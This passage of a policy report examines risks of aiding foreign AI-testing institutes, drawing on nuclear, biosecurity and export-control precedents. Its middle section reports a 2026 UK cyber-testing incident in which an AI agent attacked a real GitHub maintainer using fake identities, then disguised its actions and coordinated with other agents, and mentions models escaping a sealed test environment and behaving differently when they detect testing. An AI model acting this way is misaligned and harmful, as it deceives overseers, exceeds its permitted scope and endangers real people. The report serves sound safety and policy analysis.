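- Cooperation could advance the frontier, making AI more capable everywhere. Safety techniques often improve performance too, as training on human feedback did.
- It could help the rival more than oneself, through the results or through access to people and equipment.
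- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's power grid would require detailed knowledge of the grid.
- It could give an opening for sabotage. A rival might hide a backdoor in a shared system, or misuse resources that it received for the project.

They judge evaluation harder to cooperate on than verification or shared protocols, though they do not advise against cooperating on it. A verification mechanism checks a claim that someone has already made. If China declares how much computing power it used to train a model, inspectors only have to confirm or refute the figure, and both sides can agree beforehand what the instruments may record. This still carries some risk, because an inspector in a data centre may notice how the owner protects it.

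An evaluation is meant to uncover undeclared information. When two sides jointly test the limits of a model's hacking ability, they may learn how capable the model is, which techniques drew out that ability, and what the other side's experts know about attacking networks. They may also need privileged access to the model and the systems it runs on, which either side could tamper with.

Shared protocols are safer because they mostly record what is already widely known. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, reveals nothing about anyone's models. The danger is political, since states and companies tend to push for standards that suit them.

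An evaluation's risk depends at least as much on what it tests as on the fact that it is an evaluation. Rivals can work together on questions that test for false or biased answers without revealing military secrets. Testing is also unlikely to make the most advanced models more capable directly, because it measures a model without improving it. It may do so indirectly, because developers sometimes work hard to get the top score on a difficult test.

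This ranking is based on the nature of the work rather than on past cases of cooperation going wrong, and it leaves out the benefits, which the paper does not compare. Many of the verification methods are still at an early stage. Even a mature method might show how much computing power went into a model without showing whether the model would help someone make anthrax. A government would still need an evaluation to find that out.

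### Which of these risks shrink between partners

Most assistance would go to partners rather than rivals. The risk that shrinks most as a result is that of helping the recipient more than the funder, because a partner such as Kenya is not close to overtaking the United States in AI. The remaining risk is indirect. China might obtain from a partner what it could not get from the United States, either by theft or because the partner works with both countries, as Malaysia says it wants to.

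The risk of sabotage also shrinks, because an ally has little reason to plant a backdoor, though a third party may find the ally's network easier to break into. The risk of advancing the frontier stays about the same, because a technique that makes models more capable does so regardless of who helped invent it.

The risk that a secret question set leaks can grow with the number of institutes holding it, even if each one is trustworthy. Suppose each institute has a 5% chance of leaking the set in a given year, and that leaks are independent. If *n* institutes hold it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two institutes and 40% for all ten members of the Network. If better security cut each institute's chance to 1%, the chance for ten would be just under 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a donor might share a test freely with two institutes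 and hesitate over the tenth, even if it trusted all ten equally.

### Institutions that serve both safety and national security

Britain's institute has combined safety and security since it began. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put both within the institute's scope more than a year before "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name. Some of the institute's leaders are former GCHQ staff, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped when the institute had to tighten its own defences in 2026.

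Institutes that test AI have good reasons for their ties to the security services. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know what would help, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The AI Security Institute has argued that state-backed evaluators are unusually well placed to use such expertise in their tests. An institute without these ties would probably run worse tests of the most dangerous abilities.

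But GCHQ also spies on foreign governments and takes part in offensive cyber operations. When testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network, they warn British companies but also show British intelligence officers which model to use. Suppose the institute found a serious flaw in a chatbot that ministries in Nairobi rely on. The safety staff would want the developer to fix it, but their colleagues in intelligence might prefer to leave it open for a while, and Kenya would have no way of knowing what they decided.

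The US testing center also works with the National Security Agency (NSA), which, like GCHQ, both protects its own country's networks and breaks into other people's. In October 2026 the testing center, CISA and a center within the NSA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

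A partner that accepts training from either country could reasonably worry about who will see its trainers' notes. The donor, in turn, worries that the partner will use the training for surveillance. In many countries the security ministry is the obvious place for a testing team because it has the money, the secure rooms and the people with clearances, but it may also be the ministry most interested in surveillance. Putting the team in a civilian ministry or a university lowers that risk, but security there is weaker and staff know less about real threats.

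### The British test that reached real people

Testing can also cause unintended harm. In July 2026 Britain's AISI was comparing a new practice network with an older one. It ran an exercise 122 times in which agents running on seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open access to the internet, so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Nobody had told the agents to leave people on the internet alone.

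In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.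 The nine runs were therefore not independent, so they are a poor guide to how often the model would do this from a fresh start.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This outcome was partly luck, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed them on the 28th because its general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

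The set-up explains some of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

Both organisations later replayed the attack in simulation. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

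*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. The institute's researchers edited the summary of earlier work that an agent relies on during a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. A plain prohibition might therefore have prevented most of the trouble in July, but a failure rate of about one in eight is far too high for a test connected to the internet.

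Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

Other evaluators had accidents in the same year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems in four evaluations built by a single outside partner. The models were told they were offline, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, which real machines downloaded and ran. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a similar accident at OpenAI, where the name of an invented target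 matched a real website. Irregular, the testing company involved, found that the same problem in one test scenario had caused all the incidents its customers had disclosed.

A donor that gives ten institutes the same test environment saves each of them months of work, but any fault in the environment reaches all ten. Isolating the environment does not remove all the risk. SC Media reports that in an OpenAI test, models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

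Even Britain's large and well-connected institute had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests, and could resume most of its evaluation work only about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new institute would probably take longer to notice such an accident and to recover from it. Its donor might also have to explain why an agent it had funded was attacking a programmer in a third country. But this kind of accident requires a capable agent, a hacking task and a route to the internet, so an institute that asks a chatbot questions in Swahili runs almost no risk of it.

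### Marginal harm when open-weight models are close behind

Much of this worry may be unwarranted if dangerous abilities soon become free to download. By the British institute's measure, recent open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. A leak from a partner would then only give criminals these abilities sooner. If a partner received a safeguards-off model at its release and leaked it three months later, criminals would have its cyber abilities one to four months earlier than they otherwise would.

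They might not even bother to use it, since most of the Artex attackers the FBI studied made do with cheap Chinese models.

For hacking, I think the objection is largely right, but those months are still worth something to defenders.

Kumari notes that in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected technology companies and infrastructure operators access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. A leak before the flaws were fixed would have given attackers the same tool. The same risk returns with each new model. A partner that leaked every new model would give criminals constant access to the most advanced models, which is much worse than letting them have one model a few months early.

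The institute measured the figure of four to seven months on cyber tasks, so it is not direct evidence about biology. Being wrong about biology could also do more harm. A company can often repair its software within hours of a warning, but a population may wait many months for a vaccine, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. However, a biological project may need a year or two of laboratory work, so getting a model four months early might not speed it up much. Still, the worst case is so much worse that a donor should want a separate measurement of the gap in biology before relying on this argument.

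Releasing an open-weight model does not make secret test material public. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem, and they typically answered about half the questions correctly, with the best scoring roughly 67%, according to FedScoop. A novice who asked the best model such questions would get a wrong answer about a third of the time and could not easily tell which answers were wrong. An expert-checked answer key would remove that uncertainty. A tester's notes on how to defeat a closed model's safeguards also stay useful until the developer fixes the weakness, however good open-weight models are.

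Skilled staff make open-weight models more dangerous. The institute's measurement that these models are four to seven months behind the frontier comes from experts who know how to get the most out of a model. A novice would get less out of the same model and would in effect be further behind, but training closes some of that gap.

This advantage may not last in hacking. If open-weight models catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, as the National Cyber Security Centre expects, a trained tester might add little to what a criminal could do alone. Biologists will probably keep their advantage for longer, because handling dangerous organisms takes hands-on laboratory practice.

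## What earlier aid with dual-use technology led to

Aid for AI testing is too recent to have a record of misuse, but donors have been giving away other dual-use technology for about 70 years. The longest record is for nuclear energy, with shorter ones for safety devices for nuclear weapons, the search for new viruses, and hacking tools. Each differs from AI testing in ways that affect how much a donor can learn from it.

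### Technical help from the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its Technical Cooperation programme also helps countries use nuclear technology by providing experts, equipment and training, often for purposes unrelated to reactors, such as treating cancer with radiation or sterilising tsetse flies.

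Other projects concern the *fuel cycle*, the steps from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel. Two of these steps can also produce material for a bomb. *Enrichment* raises the share of the uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need a low share rather than the high share needed for a bomb, but the same machines can produce both. *Reprocessing* extracts plutonium from used fuel, which can then be used in new fuel or in a weapon.

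Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on its projects from 1972 onward. They counted aid for the nuclear fuel cycle separately from other aid and found that countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Such aid could contribute to a weapons programme by three routes:

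- **Resources.** Equipment from the agency may be useful for weapons work, and a government that no longer has to pay for a laboratory can spend the money on something else.
- **Knowledge.** Scientists who learn to handle nuclear material for a power station can use much of the same skill in a weapons programme.
- **Contacts.** Training introduces scientists to foreign experts and suppliers. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment work, brought home both centrifuge designs and knowledge of who sold the parts from a job with a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. That was a job rather than aid, but a fellowship abroad can provide similar contacts.

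Donors had little chance to spot a worrying project in advance. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the United States had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects for proliferation risk, and that only 3% came with any description beyond a title. A title such as "training in radiochemistry" could describe hospital work or the first step towards reprocessing nuclear fuel.

The three routes apply fairly well to AI testing. A grant can free money for a ministry's hackers, a course can teach them to defeat safeguards, and a conference can introduce them to people who sell such methods. The problem with titles also applies almost exactly, since a "workshop on AI evaluation" could cover question sets in Swahili or ways to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. The size of the risk does not carry over, because Brown and Kaplow studied government decisions to seek nuclear weapons,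 which are rare and expensive, while a single tester can misuse AI skills without any government decision.

### Whether peaceful nuclear aid spreads weapons

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers had thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

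If that is right, a safe kind of AI training may be hard to find. But suppliers do not give nuclear aid at random, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers tend to help their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. An enemy's enemy often has a dangerous neighbour, which makes it more likely both to receive aid and to want a bomb, so it might have sought weapons even without help. Researchers call this a *selection effect*, meaning that the countries that get aid already differ from those that don't.

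Selection bias can also make nuclear aid look safer than it is. An ally under American protection has less need of its own bomb, so aid to allies may look harmless even if it makes a bomb easier to build. Statistical controls for alliances and rivalries reduce this bias, but no dataset records how much each government wanted a bomb before it asked for a reactor.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply by four scholars to the 2009 article. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has tied proliferation to a narrower group of transfers that he calls *sensitive nuclear assistance*, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enrichment or reprocessing. If the danger lies mainly in these few transfers, suppliers can withhold them and go on building power stations, but if it lies in training and contact of every kind,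 they can safely offer much less.

### Why power stations rarely led to bombs

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is the most detailed challenge to the fear that civilian nuclear energy helps countries get nuclear weapons. Miller examines a narrower question than Fuhrmann. The study leaves out research reactors and agreements that were never carried out, and counts a country as having an energy programme only if it was running or building a power reactor.

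Twenty-eight countries had a nuclear energy programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries pursued them from 1954 onward, the year the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Ten of the 17 had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had started it before they began pursuing weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iran is a weak example because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Only Argentina had a power reactor in operation before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

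Miller then compared the yearly chance that a country would start pursuing weapons. The result depends on whether reactors under construction count.

| Country's situation, 1954–2000 | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years observed |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
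| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 |

Energy programmes appear to slightly lower the risk of a weapons programme under the first definition and to more than double it under the second. But the percentages imply very few cases, with one weapons programme in the first row and four in the third, so a single country can change the result considerably. When Miller left out Iran, the apparent effect under the broader definition shrank and was no longer close to statistical significance.

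Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a reactor. Miller allowed for this with *logistic regression*, a method for estimating how each of several factors changes the odds of an event. In the version that controlled for wealth and industry, a reactor running or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, and industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven. If a country would otherwise have a 0.2% chance of starting a programme each year, multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises its chance over 30 years from about 6% to about 8%.

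Even that increase may be due to chance. Miller ran nine main versions of the analysis, and in seven the estimated effect of energy programmes was negative. None was distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. With so few weapons programmes to study, the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges, but they are better evidence against a very large one.

Among countries that had already decided to seek a bomb, a nuclear energy programme gave no clear advantage either. Four of the nine with a programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Whether a programme appears to help depends on how North Korea is classified, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a reactor there. Counting North Korea as having a programme changes the success rates to 50% for countries with one and about 29% for those without.

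### What held nuclear programmes back

Miller accepts that reactors teach some things useful for weapons, but argues that they also make a weapons programme easier to notice and more expensive to pursue, and that these political effects roughly cancel the technical help.

Nuclear reactors are large, depend on foreign suppliers and usually come with inspections. Miller tested whether this made weapons programmes harder to hide, using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the programme in 15% of assessments where the country had a reactor running or under construction, and in 52% where it did not. The United States also imposed sanctions on countries with reactors in 29% of the years in which they were pursuing weapons, compared with 9% for countries without them.

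Closer attention did not make the analysts much more accurate. They overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors 48% of the time, compared with 15% for other countries. For both groups, they were right in slightly more than a third of cases. The declassified papers may also be an unrepresentative sample. Still, for a government trying to prevent a bomb, a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a real programme.

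The other restraint was dependence on supplies. Sweden designed its early nuclear programme so that power stations would also produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors needed heavy water from the United States, and using that for a bomb would have violated the spirit of their agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had found that reactors running on enriched uranium were more economical. These produced plutonium less suited to weapons and required American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States had kept the price of that fuel low, partly to steer countries towards such reactors. Sweden had other reasons to give up pursuing a bomb, but it could no longer build one without endangering its electricity plans.

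Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977. Officials expected nuclear power to supply half of the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. Most participants at one meeting concluded they had to accept American demands. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless it gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both stopped their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But they also depended on the United States for their defence, so a threat to the fuel supply was only part of the pressure.

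The restraints failed with France, India, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had energy programmes and built bombs. India and Pakistan justified plants that could make bomb material as part of their energy programmes. The United States imposed sanctions on both in the late 1970s, but gave up this leverage by waiving them when other foreign policy goals seemed more urgent.

Suppliers have also found it hard to agree on what to withhold. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but they did not reach a consensus. Barack Obama's administration tried to attach conditions to some of its own agreements, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Miller opposes making recipients publicly renounce the technology, because they could turn to suppliers such as Russia that do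 not require this, and the United States would lose both the sale and its leverage.

Refusing help does not guarantee safety either. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought one would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead worked on uranium enrichment, largely in secret, and was probably a few years from a rudimentary bomb when the Gulf War of 1990–91 interrupted the work.

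### Which nuclear lesson applies to AI testing

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they studied different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. These countries could have gained training and contacts without coming to depend on foreign fuel for electricity. Miller suggests that the restraints are much stronger for large energy programmes than for this wider range of nuclear activity.

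Training in AI evaluation looks more like the smaller kind of nuclear aid, which leaves people with skills but no power station that would lose its fuel if they misused them. A tester can practise on an open-weight model without a foreign supplier noticing. Access to a model on a developer's servers is closer to reactor fuel because the developer can cut it off. But losing access would hurt a government as a fuel embargo would have hurt Taiwan only if the government badly needed the model.

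Rival suppliers are also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear technology. Miller noted that American companies had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, which already worried American officials. With AI, a recipient can often download a Chinese model for free. Dangerous knowledge is also easier to use, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large or specialised plants to make, whereas criminals can copy a hacking method in seconds. The reassuring part of the nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to AI, though the warning about training and contacts is more applicable.

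### Locks on a rival's warheads

Aid can also make a dangerous technology safer without making it more powerful. A *permissive action link* is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from detonating it without the right code. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, partly because allied troops, or someone who overran a base, might otherwise use them.

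The United States had a reason to want the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American approach in a public speech in Michigan. Soviet engineers could understand the idea without a blueprint. The Soviet Union later installed locks, though it is hard to say how much American hints contributed.

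Later locks were harder to share. Designers buried them deep in the warhead so that a thief could not simply bypass them, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining in detail how such a lock works therefore reveals a good deal about the warhead. When China asked for help with the technology in the 1990s, the United States refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, including on training, helicopters and detection equipment, but it did not share its locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

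The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A state can help a rival build a simple device by sharing only the general idea. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, so experts from both sides have to work together to fit it into a particular weapon. Each side then risks revealing its designs or letting the other learn how to defeat its safeguards. Ding argues that such cooperation therefore requires trust between the experts as well as a shared interest in preventing accidents.

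That trust takes time to build. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. The scientists could discuss matters that McNaughton could not have raised in a speech. The arrangement also depended on unusually good relations between the two governments, which did not last.

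This precedent fits the simplest forms of AI assistance well. A government can tell a rival that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and the rival can act on the warning without seeing anyone's model. Helping the rival find out why a particular model behaves that way might require access to its inner workings. Partners start with more trust than the United States and China have, so they should be able to go further.

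A permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon, does almost nothing except prevent a detonation. Sharing these locks is therefore a better precedent for sharing warnings and safeguards than for sharing methods for breaking those safeguards.

### Searching for viruses abroad

From 2009 to 2020, USAID, the American aid agency that has since closed, funded a more ambiguous kind of protection. Its PREDICT project searched wild animals, mainly in Africa and Asia, for viruses that might infect people. The project cost about $200 million, trained thousands of people and worked with about 60 foreign laboratories. Its researchers found around a thousand viruses, most of them new to science.

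The training had a clear benefit in January 2020, when scientists in Thailand detected the first known case of Covid-19 outside China. Their laboratory had worked with PREDICT and used its method of searching for whole families of viruses, so it did not need a test designed for the new virus. Every country had an interest in that warning, and a local laboratory was in the best position to give it.

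The dispute is mostly about looking for viruses in animals before anyone falls ill. Supporters hoped to learn which viruses might cause the next pandemic and prepare for them. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that this would not work, because most animal viruses never spread among people and nobody can reliably identify the few that will. They wanted the money spent on monitoring people for infections instead.

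Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has a more disturbing objection, which is that successfully predicting which viruses could cause a pandemic would in effect identify weapons. Once scientists publish a virus's genome and good evidence that it could cause a pandemic, people with the right training could make it from synthetic DNA. Collecting samples in bat caves and growing viruses in laboratories can also lead to accidents.

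USAID nonetheless started a larger search in 2021, a five-year, $125 million project called DEEP VZN that aimed to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. The agency ended it early, in 2023, after criticism from scientists and officials, as David Willman reported in *The BMJ*. Nobody has documented an outbreak caused by either project or a weapon made from their findings. But a decade without documented harm is weak reassurance, because an attack would need to happen only once.

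Another American grant shows how hard it can be to supervise work abroad. From 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses, and about $600,000 of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, researchers put parts of newly found viruses into a known one and used the resulting viruses to infect mice that had a human receptor. Some of these mice became sicker than those infected with the original virus. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this result promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this.

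NIH later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and did not get them. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively, and the department barred the Wuhan institute from its funding for ten years. NIH says the viruses studied under the grant were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have been its source. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, but the failure of supervision is well documented either way.

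The same failure could occur when a donor funds an AI testing team in another country. The donor may also have to rely on an intermediary, and may discover only after an accident that it cannot see the logs. The danger of publishing a discovery applies less well to AI, because a developer can repair a closed model after testers find a weakness, while nobody can repair a virus that already exists in bats. Open-weight models fall between the two, since nobody can recall them.

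### Export controls that caught defenders

Governments have also tried to stop dual-use tools from spreading, and one attempt shows how easily a rule can restrict people it wasn't aimed at. About 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added tools related to "intrusion software" to the control list. Intrusion software evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The members were mainly concerned about European companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

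The negotiators tried to spare researchers. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, which defenders often share for analysis. But a description of a newly found vulnerability could count as such technology if it was detailed enough for a company to reproduce and fix the flaw, and much of the information people exchange while responding to an attack could count too.

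In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rules and received more than 260 comments, many of them critical. Under the proposal, a company might have needed an export licence to discuss a flaw with its own engineers abroad. Later that year, the legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws to manufacturers. The Commerce Department shelved its proposal, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members.

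In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents from their export controls. The United States adopted its version in 2022, with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports. The exception is narrower for some foreign governments, and it does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission. The revised rules thus took more account of who would receive a tool and how they would use it.

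It is less clear that the controls reduced the abuse that prompted them. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its lists, and the Israeli defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that governments used against journalists and dissidents. Supporters of the controls can reply that without licensing Italy would have had no licence to revoke, while critics can point out that licensing achieves little when the government issuing the licence wants the sale to go ahead.

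This precedent is technically the closest to AI testing, since many of the tools are the same. A broad ban on exporting methods for defeating safeguards could stop a British tester from telling an American developer about a flaw. It would also leave a lot uncontrolled. The Wassenaar controls exempt software that is already in the public domain, and China is not a member, so they would hardly have affected Artex when its Chinese developer was offering it for free. The case is less informative about the effects of aid, because it concerns a restriction on private exports and research.

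### What separated safer aid from riskier aid

The clearest difference among past cases is how close the aid came to the hardest step in causing harm. People who disagree about civilian nuclear aid still mostly treat enrichment and reprocessing as its most dangerous parts, because material for a bomb is so hard to get. A donor in another field has to work out which step is hardest there. In biology it may be the laboratory skill or the choice of virus. In hacking it has often been expertise, which AI now makes easier to obtain, so the hardest step can change while a grant is still running.

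Aid was also safer when the recipient continued to need something from the donor. Supplying fuel gave the United States leverage over Taiwan that supplying textbooks would not have. But the best examples all involve friends of the United States, and the leverage weakens as soon as another supplier offers the same thing without conditions. A donor that relies on this leverage also has to be willing to cut off a friend, which the United States was not always prepared to do with India and Pakistan.

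How much of the work the donor could see also mattered. Inspectors could visit a declared reactor, but American reviewers had little more than titles for most IAEA projects, and NIH could not get the laboratory notebooks from Wuhan. If someone is actually looking, visibility makes misuse riskier for the recipient and gives the donor time to respond, although the recipient can still do harm.

Tacit knowledge is harder to classify. The United States did not share its more complex locks with rivals because passing on the tacit knowledge would have required experts to work so closely together. In ordinary aid, that close work is often the purpose of the programme, and trainees keep what they learn after the donor leaves. The choice of trainees, and what happens to their jobs when the money ends, therefore matter more than they would for a gift of software.

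Findings about weaknesses were safest when held by people who could fix those weaknesses. A software company can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, which is why the Wassenaar members eventually exempted vulnerability disclosure from their export controls. If researchers publish evidence that an animal virus could cause a pandemic, defenders and attackers learn of it at the same time, and the defenders may need much longer to act.

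The recipient's motives may matter more than any of this. Fuhrmann found that the link between nuclear aid and weapons was strongest in countries that faced security threats. By analogy, a government at war, or one that fears its own opposition, has more reason to turn a testing team into a hacking team. The same government may also be under constant cyberattack and have the greatest need for testers.

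## Access to the most capable models across borders

The United States has leverage over foreign governments that want to test American AI models. It had similar leverage over Taiwan, which it could press to give up its nuclear weapons programme because it controlled the fuel for Taiwan's power stations. In 2026, the United States used some of its leverage over AI testing on its allies. Britain pays for its own testers but still could not test one of the most capable models when it came out.

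The price of using a model is rarely the obstacle to testing it. In September 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $50 per million tokens of output for Claude Fable 5.1, its most capable public model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A test of 1,000 questions, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, would cost $110. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with its full hacking and biology abilities, according to AWS (2026). Anthropic offered that version only to American organisations, so a foreign government could not have bought access at any price.

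A foreign tester can use a model only if the developer is willing to share it and the developer's government allows it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use its new model, and most European agencies were not among them. In June Anthropic wanted to serve foreign customers, but the US government forbade it. A bigger grant to a testing institute would not have changed either decision.

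Money does help once a tester has access, because a low-budget test gives a model little computing time and can make it look less dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute warned in July that such tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models' hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

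| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public access | How the released product behaves for any user, safeguards included | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability; anything before release |
| Pre-deployment access | The same, while the developer can still repair or delay the model | Abilities behind the safeguards, if the developer leaves them on |
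| Safeguards-off access | Something close to the most the model can do | How well the public version resists misuse |
| Possession of the weights (the model's parameters) | What the model can do, how it works inside and how it behaves after further training | How well the developer's separate filters work |

A tester with only public access may not be testing the right model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for harmful requests. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A tester who gave Fable 5 a hundred hacking tasks might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 on many of them. Users get a notice when this happens, so a careful tester can exclude those tasks, but they are probably the ones a government most wants to know about. A blocked request is not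 necessarily dangerous, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

Pre-deployment access refers only to when access is given. A government can get a model a month before launch with every safeguard in place, or a less restricted version months after launch. Testing before launch is more useful for repairs because the developer can fix a fault before the public finds it.

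Access to a version with safeguards off also lets testers measure how much the safeguards block. Suppose a model can complete eight of ten hacking tasks with its safeguards off but only one with them on. A tester with both versions can see that the safeguards block seven tasks, while a tester with only public access sees one success and cannot tell how many more, if any, a *jailbreak* (a method of getting past the safeguards) would allow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were such a pair, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards rather than none.

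Testers who hold a model's weights can keep working regardless of what the developer or its government decides. They can also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later. Any institute with enough computing power has this access to open-weight models. The disputes of 2026 were about using closed models on their developers' servers, which gives testers much less access.

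### Three models called Mythos

Anthropic released three models under the name Mythos between April and September 2026, and press reports sometimes confuse them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, for instance, dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, but the model released that month was Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | First users | Britain's institute | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
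|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations | Tested it in April | No confirmed access |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small group of trusted partners | Had it by July | Got it in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | American organisations | No access at release | No access at release |

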